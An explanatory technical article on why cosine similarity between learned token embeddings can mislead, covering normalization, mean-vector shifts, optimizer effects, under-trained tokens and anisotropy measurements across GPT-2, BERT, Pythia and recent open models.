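# Pitfalls of cosine similarity between learned token embeddings

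## What does a cosine between two token embeddings measure?

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. A language model stores each token in its vocabulary as a vector, and researchers who study a model's weights often use the cosine between two of these vectors to measure how similar the tokens are. They interpret a value near 1 as "almost the same" and a value near 0 as "unrelated". Whether that interpretation is right depends on how the model uses the vectors.

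### From a token to a probability

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use heavily because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model has learned one vector for each token, with 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2. These vectors are the rows of the embedding matrix W_E, and each is called a token embedding, or input embedding. A token's embedding is the same whatever text surrounds the token. Deeper in the network, every vector depends on context, so results there depend on which texts are sampled. For this reason, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) restricts its measurements to input embeddings.

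After the lookup, each position in the text has a vector that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the token embedding (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position). Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of the layers so far.

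Layers do not receive the stream at its raw size. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, call layer-wise normalization an essential component of virtually all large transformer models. The older form is LayerNorm. For a vector x with d coordinates,

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b

where μ is the average of the d coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and the gain g and bias b are learned vectors. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe the part before gain and bias in geometric terms. It removes the component of x along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), brings what remains to length 1, and multiplies by √d. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer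 Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, skips the subtraction:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Under either formula, multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change the output. LayerNorm subtracts μ, the average of a single vector's coordinates. This is easy to confuse with centering an embedding matrix, which subtracts the average vector of all tokens from each token's vector.

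After the last layer and a final normalization, the model holds a vector h, the final hidden state. The unembedding matrix W_U has one row u_i per token (its unembedding, or output embedding), and the dot product u_i · h is that token's logit, a raw score. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

p_i = exp(u_i · h) / Σ_j exp(u_j · h)

Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same amount to every logit multiplies numerator and denominator by the same factor.

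*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended using one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembeddings. Models that do this, such as GPT-2, are called tied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. In an untied model, every pair of tokens has two cosines, one from each matrix, and the two can differ. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that a tied model's matrix is more similar to the unembeddings of a comparable untied model than to that model's input embeddings.

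### The calculation

The dot product of two vectors a and b multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of a · a. The cosine is then

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

and it equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Take a = (3, 4) and b = (5, 0). Their dot product is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15, both have length 5, and the cosine is 15 / 25 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. One gets the same number by first dividing each vector by its length, which gives (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and then taking the dot product.

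If the cosine between a and b is 0.6, the projection of a onto the line through b is 0.6 times as long as a. Squared lengths add across perpendicular directions, so b's direction accounts for 36% of a's squared length. Small cosines are weaker than they look, because at a cosine of 0.1 the projection is one tenth as long as a and accounts for only 1% of its squared length.

### What researchers use it for

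People most often use the cosine between token embeddings to list a token's nearest neighbours, the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine with its own. Press and Wolf explain why such a list should make sense. A network should react similarly to synonyms, which should push their input embeddings together, and it should give similar scores to interchangeable words, which should push their output embeddings together. They tested this on five benchmarks by correlating cosine distances between word vectors with human ratings of how related the words are. For the output embeddings of a small recurrent language model trained on the text8 corpus, the rank correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.50. The cosines therefore carried information about meaning, at least in a 2016 model whose vocabulary consisted of whole words. But we can't tell from a rank correlation what a particular cosine, such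 as 0.6, implies about one pair of words.

Researchers also use token embeddings to describe a direction inside the model in words. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) multiply a vector of parameters from some layer by the embedding matrix to get one score per token, then keep the few tokens with the highest scores. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the top tokens for the changes in its parameters were words that express opinions about films. Their scores are dot products. Using cosines would have divided each score by the length of the token's vector, moving tokens with long vectors down the list. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) does use cosines, between GPT-2's residual stream and the embedding of the most likely next token, and reports that they rise from layer to layer. These cosines compare a hidden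 state with a weight vector, so they depend on the input text, unlike cosines between two rows of the embedding matrix.

A third use of the cosine is to estimate interference. Many researchers think that models store far more concepts than the space has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Luisto calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal when their cosine lies between −ε and ε, so ε = 0.1 allows angles from about 84 to 96 degrees. If a layer measures how much of direction a is present by taking a dot product with a, then any other vector b in the residual stream contributes to the result in proportion to its cosine with a. Someone who finds a cosine near 0 between two token vectors will therefore conclude that the model can tell the tokens apart with little interference.

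Calculating cosines between token embeddings takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. One can download the embedding matrix and compare every pair of tokens without choosing any input sentences.

### What leaves a cosine alone and what moves it

The two vectors from the example, a = (3, 4) and b = (5, 0), are enough to show the behaviour that matters.

| Operation | a becomes | b becomes | Cosine |
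|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | 0.60 |
| Rotate both by 90 degrees | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| Multiply b alone by 10 | (3, 4) | (50, 0) | 0.60 |
| Add (10, 10) to both | (13, 14) | (15, 10) | 0.97 |
| Add (−3, 0) to both | (0, 4) | (2, 0) | 0.00 |
| Double the first coordinate of both | (6, 4) | (10, 0) | 0.83 |
| Double the second coordinate of both | (3, 8) | (5, 0) | 0.35 |

Applying the same rotation to two embeddings doesn't change their cosine. If Q is a rotation matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity, so (Qa) · (Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a · b, and lengths are preserved for the same reason. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing what the model does. Strictly, this requires first absorbing the normalization's learned parameters into neighbouring weights. This invariance is a point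 in favour of cosine, because a measure that changed under rotation would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Multiplying a vector by a positive number also leaves the cosine unchanged, even if each vector has a different factor. Multiplying one of the two vectors by a negative number flips the cosine's sign. The plain dot product and ordinary distance, by contrast, change when one vector gets longer.

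An invertible linear map applied to all vectors preserves their cosines only if it is a rotation or reflection combined with a single scale factor, according to *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019). *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that such maps also preserve every list of nearest neighbours, and shows that maps that stretch some directions more than others generally do not.

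Adding the same vector to every embedding is not a linear map, and it can change cosines drastically. As the added vector grows, it dominates both a and b, and their cosine approaches 1 whatever it was before. Trained matrices do contain such a shared component, which is part of why Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 over all pairs of GPT-2's input embeddings. Shifting all the unembeddings this way has no effect on a model's output probabilities. If every unembedding u_i becomes u_i + c, every logit changes by the same c · h, and softmax cancels it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks this numerically with 10 classes, 32 dimensions and 1,000 random hidden states. Over 100 trials that combined such a shift with an invertible change of coordinates, compensated in the hidden states, the probabilities never moved by more than about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Two untied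 models could therefore make identical predictions while the cosine between the same two unembeddings is 0.60 in one and 0.97 in the other. In a tied model, the shift would also alter the input embeddings, so behaviour would generally change.

Rescaling single coordinates can raise or lower a cosine, as the last two rows of the table show. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyzes this effect in matrix factorization, a simple linear method behind many recommender systems, which learns one matrix of vectors for users and another for items. If the training penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices, multiplying any coordinate by a factor in one matrix and dividing it by the same factor in the other changes the cosines between items but not the predictions. In the paper's full-rank case, one choice of factors makes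 the cosine between every pair of different items exactly 0. Penalizing each matrix separately prevents this arbitrary rescaling. The proof covers linear models; Steck et al. expect similar problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the training objective is at fault, and that the freedom disappears once training holds all vectors at length 1. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary language model, because the softmax formula above uses dot products of unembeddings whose lengths are unconstrained.

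Transformers also rescale coordinates explicitly, through the gain g in each normalization. A gain of (2, 1) would raise the example pair's cosine from 0.60 to 0.83. The cosine between two raw rows of W_E therefore generally differs from the cosine between the vectors that the first attention layer operates on. Dar and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their analysis because, they argue, normalization changes magnitude and not direction. This is true of the division by σ but not of the gain or the subtraction of μ. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) names this omission as a limitation of their work and includes LayerNorm in its own analysis of GPT-2's first-layer weights. For models that keep position information out of the residual stream, as those of Elhage and colleagues do, a simple fix is to apply the first normalization to every row of W_E before computing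 cosines.

### What the lengths do

Cosine similarity ignores vector length. Steck and colleagues describe the usual motivation as an assumption that a learned vector's length matters less than its direction. There is some basis for this assumption. GPT-2's common tokens tend to have shorter vectors than its rare ones, and someone interested in meaning may want to ignore that difference. Ignoring scale also makes models easier to compare. Luisto found that the average length of a token vector was about 4 in GPT-2 and about 522 in T5-small, a small Google model.

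Unlike a cosine, a logit depends on the length of the token's unembedding. Suppose a = (3, 4) and b = (5, 0) are the unembeddings of two tokens and the final hidden state is h = (0.4, 0.3). The logits are 2.4 and 2.0, so the first token is about one and a half times as probable as the second. Doubling b leaves its cosine with a at 0.6 but raises its logit to 4.0, which makes the second token about five times as probable as the first.

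Real lengths vary less than that. In GPT-2, the standard deviation is about 11% of the average length, according to Luisto, and half of all tokens have lengths between 3.67 and 4.25. Even this much variation can matter because softmax is exponential. If a vector of average length gives a logit of 10, one that is 11% longer in the same direction gives 11.1, which roughly triples the token's odds against any other token.

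On the input side, an embedding's length has a less direct effect. The stream is a sum of vectors, and a longer embedding keeps its direction better when other vectors are added to it. Normalization would erase the length of an embedding on its own, but it acts on the whole sum, so this difference in direction remains. For example, adding (0, 5) turns a stream at (5, 0) by 45 degrees but a stream at (10, 0) by about 27 degrees. Two tokens whose embeddings have a cosine of exactly 1 can therefore reach the next layer as vectors with different directions.

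## Why can two unrelated tokens have a cosine of 0.9?

GPT-Neo 125M is an open language model from EleutherAI, about as large as the smallest GPT-2. In *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, Neel Nanda (2023) took 5,000 random tokens from its vocabulary and computed the cosine between the input embeddings of every pair. The average was above 0.9. Most random pairs of tokens are unrelated, so a cosine of 0.9 between two GPT-Neo embeddings does not show that the tokens are similar. The same calculation on GPT-2 Small gives an average of about 0.3.

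In an exercise for people learning to interpret models, Nanda attributes these high cosines to the very long mean vector of GPT-Neo's embeddings. A typical token has a cosine of about 0.95 with that mean, so the embeddings all consist mostly of the same vector, and even unrelated tokens have a high cosine with each other.

### How the mean vector sets the average cosine

Call the mean vector m and write each token's embedding as e_i = m + r_i, where the remainder r_i is whatever distinguishes this token from the average. The dot product of two embeddings then has four parts:

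e_i · e_j = m · m + m · r_i + m · r_j + r_i · r_j

By the definition of a mean, the remainders add up to zero. Averaged over all pairs, the last three parts therefore vanish and only m · m, the squared length of the mean vector, is left. (The average includes each token paired with itself, which makes no practical difference with 50,000 tokens.) If all embeddings have roughly the same length L, dividing by L² turns dot products into cosines:

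average cosine ≈ (‖m‖ / L)²

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) save computation by calculating the average cosine exactly from the mean of the vectors, after dividing each vector by its length. The squared length of that mean is the average cosine, apart from a small correction for self-pairs. For GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes one pass through 50,257 vectors instead of a comparison of about 1.26 billion pairs.

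In GPT-Neo, a token embedding typically has a cosine of 0.95 with the mean, so two unrelated tokens should have a cosine of about 0.95² ≈ 0.90, close to what Nanda measured. For other models, we can start from the lengths. The next table covers six models from 2018 and 2019. BERT is a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, and RoBERTa is Facebook's retrained version of it.

| Model | Average token length | Length of mean vector | Ratio | Predicted average cosine |
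|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 1.40 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| BERT-base, cased | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large, cased | 1.53 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa-base | 3.65 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa-large | 4.36 | 2.53 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.96 | 2.05 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

We can check two of these predictions against direct measurements. The average cosine over all pairs is 0.33 in RoBERTa-large, and Luisto measured 0.27 in GPT-2. So the approximation works well, and the average cosine of a matrix measures little more than the length of its mean vector relative to its token vectors.

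Four invented vectors illustrate the effect on individual pairs: (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0). Their mean is (10, 0), so centering leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point up, down, right and left.

| Pair | Cosine before centering | Cosine after centering |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | −1 |
| (10, 1) and (11, 0) | 0.995 | 0 |
| (11, 0) and (9, 0) | 1 | −1 |

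Before centering, the highest cosine belongs to two vectors that lie on opposite sides of the mean.

For real embeddings, a slightly simplified formula gives the size of the distortion. Let q be the squared ratio from above, 0.90 for GPT-Neo and 0.27 for GPT-2, and suppose that the remainders are perpendicular to the mean and about equally long. If the remainders of two tokens have a cosine of ρ, the full embeddings have a cosine of

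q + (1 − q) ρ

Unrelated tokens (ρ = 0) have a cosine of 0.90 in GPT-Neo and 0.27 in GPT-2. With ρ = 0.5, the cosine is 0.95 in GPT-Neo and 0.64 in GPT-2. A pair in GPT-2 would need ρ ≈ 0.86 to reach 0.9. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore strong evidence of some relation in GPT-2 but unremarkable in GPT-Neo.

Nanda concludes that one should check whether the zero point of the data is meaningful. Cosine similarity depends on the angle measured from the origin, and nothing in a transformer gives the all-zeros embedding a special role. He usually centers his data for this reason, though he doesn't treat it as a universal rule. He says he has no great explanation for why GPT-Neo has such a long mean vector and other models don't. His best guess is that it acts as a bias term that helps control the scale in LayerNorm. This could work because embeddings that share a large component all have nearly the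 same spread of coordinates, so LayerNorm divides them all by nearly the same σ. Otherwise, he says, the shared vector is more or less a free variable, since later layers can learn biases that compensate for it. GPT-Neo also adds a learned vector for each position, and the average of those vectors could play the same role.

### A narrow cone or a shifted cloud

Researchers have described the geometry behind these high cosines in two ways. Gao and colleagues called the phenomenon "representation degeneration" in 2019, and since then the usual description has been that trained embeddings occupy a narrow cone. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) still opens with that phrase. In 2021, Biś and colleagues argued that the embeddings have only drifted together in one direction, without collapsing into a cone. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) adopt this second view in *Better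 Embeddings with Coupled Adam* and describe the whole problem as a shift of the mean embedding away from the origin.

The two descriptions are easy to confuse because a shifted cloud looks like a cone from the origin. Points spread evenly over a sphere around the origin lie in every direction from it. If the whole sphere moves far enough to one side, all of its points lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, although their positions relative to each other haven't changed.

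Part of the evidence for the cone came from the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In trained models, one singular value is much larger than the rest. A shifted sphere produces the same pattern, because all its points lie far along the direction of the shift. In RoBERTa-large, the direction with the largest singular value has a cosine of 0.99 with the mean vector, as expected from a shift.

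"Narrow" is also a strange word for most of these models. A typical GPT-2 token has a cosine of 0.52 with the mean, which is an angle of about 59 degrees. The word fits GPT-Neo better, where the angle is about 18 degrees.

Centering separates the two hypotheses. If the embeddings had really collapsed onto a few directions, they would still be squeezed together after one subtracted the mean, whereas a shifted ball would be round again. The average cosine is no help here, because centering brings it close to 0 whatever the shape of the cloud. Researchers therefore use a different score, based on the function

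Z(c) = Σ_i exp(c · e_i)

where c is a vector of length 1. If the embeddings are spread evenly around the origin, Z(c) is about the same for every c. The isotropy score is the smallest value of Z divided by the largest, over the directions that belong to the singular values, and a score of 1 means perfectly even. Centering raises it from 0.39 to 0.98 in BERT-base uncased, from 0.12 to 0.91 in GPT-2 Small, and from 0.07 to 0.64 in RoBERTa-large.

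This is weaker support for the shifted cloud than it seems. If the only irregularity in a matrix is a mean vector of length ‖m‖, Z differs by a factor of exp(‖m‖) between the direction of the mean and a direction perpendicular to it, and the score should be about exp(−‖m‖). That gives 0.39 for BERT-base uncased, 0.13 for GPT-2 Small and 0.08 for RoBERTa-large, almost exactly the scores measured before centering. So the score mainly measures the length of the mean vector, and it is expected to improve when the mean is removed.

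Even after centering, the score is not very sensitive to differences in variance between directions. If GPT-2's centered embeddings follow a bell curve along each direction, a score of 0.91 still allows one direction to have about twelve times the average variance. Unlike a cosine, the score also depends on scale. Shrinking all the embeddings far enough would bring every Z(c) close to the number of tokens and the score close to 1, even if all the embeddings pointed the same way. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk note that a newer measure, IsoScore, uses only the covariance of the embeddings, so the mean does not affect it.

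The shifted cloud also has exceptions. Machina and Mercer projected the unembeddings of several newer models onto two dimensions. Only the two smallest models in EleutherAI's Pythia series looked like a narrow cone. The large Pythia models formed an X near the origin. Falcon-7B had an odd structure that centering didn't change, and centering hardly improved its isotropy score. A shared shift explains the high average cosine in most models that researchers have examined, but removing it doesn't necessarily leave the embeddings evenly spread.

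### How training moves the mean

At the start of training, the embeddings are random vectors around the origin, so the mean vector is close to zero. Something in training has to move it. Gao and colleagues looked for the answer in the best possible position for a rare token. Machina and Mercer summarize their proof, which relies on the final LayerNorm. Before gain and bias, the coordinates of a normalized vector n add up to zero. The final hidden state is h = g ⊙ n + b, so dividing each of its coordinates by the corresponding gain and adding up the results gives

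Σ_k h_k / g_k = Σ_k n_k + Σ_k b_k / g_k = Σ_k b_k / g_k

The right-hand side does not depend on the text, so the vector (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d) has the same dot product with every hidden state the model can produce. Unless that dot product is zero, moving a token's unembedding in the appropriate direction along this vector lowers the token's logit by the same amount in every context. If the token is almost never the correct next token, lowering its logit nearly always improves the prediction. If thousands of rare tokens moved this way, they would share a large component.

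Machina and Mercer object that this describes the best solution, not necessarily the one that training finds. The proof also assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed while the unembeddings change. It depends on LayerNorm's subtraction of μ, so it does not apply to models that end with RMSNorm, which does not force the coordinates of n to sum to zero.

Biś and colleagues looked at single training steps instead. Suppose that the correct next token is t. The loss is −log p_t, and its gradient with respect to the unembedding of token i is

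∂loss/∂u_i = (p_i − δ_it) h

where δ_it is 1 if i is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Training moves parameters against the gradient. The correct token's unembedding moves towards the hidden state h, in proportion to 1 − p_t, and every other unembedding moves away from h, in proportion to its own probability p_i. In GPT-2, each prediction thus pushes 50,256 vectors in one direction and a single vector in the opposite one. Biś and colleagues called this the common enemy effect. In a tied model, the same vectors are also the input embeddings, which is how a pressure from the output side can produce a puzzle like Nanda's.

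Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that this account is incomplete, because the pushes have different sizes and cancel exactly. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of (p_i − δ_it) h over all tokens is zero. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct, their unembeddings move by +0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h in units of the learning rate. These movements add up to zero, so the mean of the three vectors doesn't change. Under plain gradient descent, the gradients from the output layer could never shift the mean.

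However, the standard optimizer for language models is Adam, not plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the parameter's update by the square root of that average. Parameters with small gradients therefore get larger updates than they otherwise would. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured these running averages for token embeddings in several models and found them roughly proportional to how often the token occurs in the training data. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its updates are therefore multiplied by a factor about 100 times larger. If the third token in the example is rare and gets a factor of 10, the moves become +0.4h, −0.3h and −1.0h, so they no longer cancel and the mean moves away from h.

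They tested this explanation by changing the optimizer. Their variant, Coupled Adam, averages the squared gradients over the whole vocabulary, so every token gets the same factor. They trained GPT-2-style models with 125 million parameters in three ways, always using standard Adam outside the embeddings. The table gives the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the token vectors.

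| Training tokens | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With standard Adam, 0.82 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.67. With the other two optimizers, the average cosine is practically zero. This comparison is the best causal evidence in the literature, because all three optimizers were tested on the same data and architecture and each result is an average over three runs.

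The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that models need the shared vector. At 20 billion training tokens, the test loss was 2.97 with Coupled Adam and 3.03 with standard Adam. For larger models, with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, the losses were 2.129 with Coupled Adam and 2.131 with standard Adam. Standard Adam did slightly better when the larger models were trained on only a quarter as much data. A long mean vector may still be useful to a particular model such as GPT-Neo, but a model can evidently do about as well without one.

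Some of the shift is still unexplained. In that 2.6-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 0.14 even with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, since their derivation leaves out the gradients that reach a tied matrix from the input side, but they did not test this. The ratio also does not always grow with more training. It rose steadily in the small models, but in the 1.3-billion-parameter models it was 0.45 after 26 billion tokens and 0.43 after 105 billion.

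Machina and Mercer add that the direction of the push changes with every prediction, because h does. Pushes from different predictions partly cancel while the hidden states point in many directions, but reinforce each other once the hidden states have a common direction. They tracked the isotropy of Pythia-70M's unembedding matrix across 21 checkpoints, and the results fit this explanation. The isotropy score dropped sharply at first, recovered, and then began a long decline about a third of the way through training. By the end of training, the matrix was almost completely anisotropic. They could not say what triggered the decline.

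### Rare tokens shift the most

The mean vector makes up a larger share of some embeddings than others, so it can change the order of cosines as well as squeeze them into a smaller range. If the share were equal, the order would hardly change. Under both Gao's argument and the gradient account, tokens that are seldom the correct answer should move furthest, since little pulls them back.

BERT's vocabulary contains 994 placeholder tokens that never occurred in the training data, either as inputs or as correct answers. The output layer only ever pushed their embeddings away from hidden states, so these embeddings show the effect of those pushes alone. The vocabulary is roughly ordered by frequency, so common and rare tokens are easy to pick out for comparison. The placeholders have an average cosine of 0.27 with a thousand very common tokens and 0.63 with a thousand rare ones. Since the placeholders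 have no meaning, neither number can reflect similarity of meaning. The rare tokens resemble them because both went through much the same training.

This makes some false neighbours predictable. Two rare tokens can have a high cosine just because both are rare, while a rare and a common token with related meanings can have a lower one. Subtracting a single mean vector from the whole matrix can't completely correct this, because rare tokens have more of the shared component than the mean does. Even after centering, tokens of similar frequency tend to stay close together. *Kronecker Embeddings* cites a similar 2018 finding by Mu and Viswanath that the mean and a few other dominant directions in older word vectors mostly reflected word frequency.

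The same effect can help find tokens that a model almost never saw in training. A tokenizer is often built from different text than the model later trains on, so its vocabulary can include such tokens. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from the GPT-2 tokenizer. These tokens can make a model hallucinate or produce garbled text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the weights of over 20 open models for them. For models with tied embeddings, they averaged the output embeddings of a few tokens known to be unused and ranked the vocabulary by cosine distance from that average. They then prompted the model to repeat each token in the top 2% and counted those it gave a probability below 1%.

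The method confirmed 67 of 999 candidates in GPT-2 XL and 3,161 of 5,117 in Gemma 2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000. Severely under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. OLMo v1.7's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their measures with the actual token counts, and the two correlated strongly across the whole range of frequencies. They also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 suitable tokens in OLMo's vocabulary. Of the 191 tokens that failed, 175 were already among the top 2%.

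They suggest that the model learns a constant vector, present in every hidden state, that gives these tokens very negative logits when their unembeddings point in the opposite direction. This is close to what Gao's argument predicts. It also means that a cosine of 0.9 between two such unembeddings shows that both tokens were undertrained.

In an untied model, a token that never appears in the input gets no gradient on its input embedding. The embedding either keeps its small initial value or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay, as is common. Land and Bartolo therefore use the length of the input embedding, rather than its direction, to find under-trained tokens in untied models. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction, so two of these input embeddings should still point in their random initial directions and have a cosine near 0. The same two tokens could have a cosine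 close to 1 in the unembedding matrix.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Two groups have published papers with contradictory titles about whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot suggested that it might be in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), and titled a 2024 paper *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. Machina and Mercer's 2024 title says that it isn't. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different vectors.

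Godey and colleagues measured hidden states, the context-dependent vectors inside the network. They reasoned that if rare tokens alone caused anisotropy, models that read characters or bytes should have much less of it, because such models have hardly any rare symbols. They ran four kinds of character-aware models on Wikipedia text and found clearly positive average cosines in at least one layer of every model. Speech models had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Some image models were exceptions, including one that was isotropic in every layer.

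They also added a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer. As they made this vector longer, the layer's attention became sharper, with each position concentrating on fewer others. In a series of BERT checkpoints, the vectors that determine attention drifted in shared directions during training while attention sharpened. They propose that transformers need sharp attention and that a shared drift is an easy way to get it. This would explain shared components inside the network, but it is little evidence about the rows of W_E or W_U, which they did not measure.

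Machina and Mercer measured both the input embeddings and the unembeddings in the Pythia models, where the two matrices are untied. The input embeddings had isotropy scores close to 1 at every size. The unembeddings scored between 0.73 and 0.82 in models with at least 410 million parameters, while Biś and colleagues had found scores of at most 0.59 in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The score depends on the length of the vectors, which makes comparisons between model families less certain. But Machina and Mercer also found low average cosines in the final hidden states, such as 0.14 in Pythia-6.9B, and cosines don't depend on length.

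Their results on hidden states also fit what Godey and colleagues found. In the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine was high, and it fell only in the last transformer layer. A model can therefore have both a well-spread embedding matrix and strongly anisotropic hidden states. The Pythia embedding results are the relevant ones for comparing token embeddings, and they show that a large shared component is not inevitable.

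It is less clear why the large Pythia models avoid anisotropy. Machina and Mercer suspect that untied matrices are the reason. The gradient account supports this for the input embeddings, since the softmax never pushes directly on an untied W_E. But they did not train otherwise identical models with and without tying, and GPT-NeoX-20B, which is also untied and has similar architecture and training data, scored clearly lower for isotropy than the large Pythia models. They also found that the large Pythia models have an unusually small bias b relative to the gain g in the final LayerNorm. That would weaken the constant direction in Gao's argument, although it could as easily be a consequence of isotropy as a cause.

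*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* argues that syntax also contributes to anisotropy, because syntactic structure favours representations that lie close to a few linear dimensions. Some anisotropy would then reflect the data rather than a defect of training. Byte-level and speech models are anisotropic too, so several causes probably act together, with their relative importance varying across the network.

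### Recent open models

Most of the measurements come from models that are now old. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosines between input embeddings for 45 open models, including several from 2025. His table lists a threshold, the average cosine plus two standard deviations, but not the average itself. He intends the threshold to separate chance similarity from real relationships. If the cosines in a matrix followed a bell curve, about 2% of pairs would lie above the threshold.

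| Model | Dimensions | Average plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 7,168 | 0.059 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 0.074 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 2,880 | 0.230 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.282 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 0.416 |
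| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 |

The models fall into two groups. In one, every threshold is below 0.1, so the average cosine must be close to zero and a cosine of 0.9 would be very unusual. In the other, every threshold is above 0.2, and Guha reports average cosines that typically range from 0.1 to 0.9.

Gemma 7B is an extreme case even within the second group. The table isn't enough to work out its average cosine, because an average of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05 would give nearly the same threshold as an average of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Either way, unrelated tokens in Gemma 7B can easily have a cosine of 0.9. Guha attributes this to some peculiarity of the model's training or architecture, but did not investigate the cause.

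Nearly all models in the second group are tied, but tying doesn't separate the groups perfectly. Model size doesn't explain the division well either. Small models tend to have higher thresholds, but TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, has a lower one than Gemma 3 27B. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, is in the second group despite its size. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six large models and found GPT OSS 120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the runner-up, by that paper's measure.

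Guha concludes that embeddings in the second group can't serve as distinguishable, nearly perpendicular directions. They are far from perpendicular, but the derivation with the mean vector shows why they can still be distinguishable. If the high cosines come from a shared vector, a layer that takes the embeddings as input can cancel that vector's contribution with a bias, and the remaining components may be as well separated as in any other model. Guha's table doesn't include thresholds computed after centering, which would show whether this is true of Gemma 7B.

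## Can a few large coordinates decide the result?

A dot product adds up one term per coordinate, so a cosine does too:

cos(u, v) = Σ_k u_k v_k / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If two vectors both have a large value in the same coordinate, that coordinate's term can outweigh all the others together. Take u = (10, 1, −2, 2) and v = (10, −1, 2, −2). Both have a squared length of 109, and the four terms are

100/109 − 1/109 − 4/109 − 4/109 ≈ 0.92 − 0.01 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.83

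Without the first coordinate, the vectors are (1, −2, 2) and (−1, 2, −2). These are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1.

### Large mean or large variance

How much a large coordinate distorts cosine similarity depends on whether it varies between tokens. We can add a third vector w that ends in (2, −1, 2) and starts with either 10 or −10.

| Pair | w starts with 10 | w starts with −10 | Without the first coordinate |
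|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 0.83 | 0.83 | −1 |
| u and w | 0.99 | −0.84 | 0.89 |
| v and w | 0.84 | −0.99 | −0.89 |

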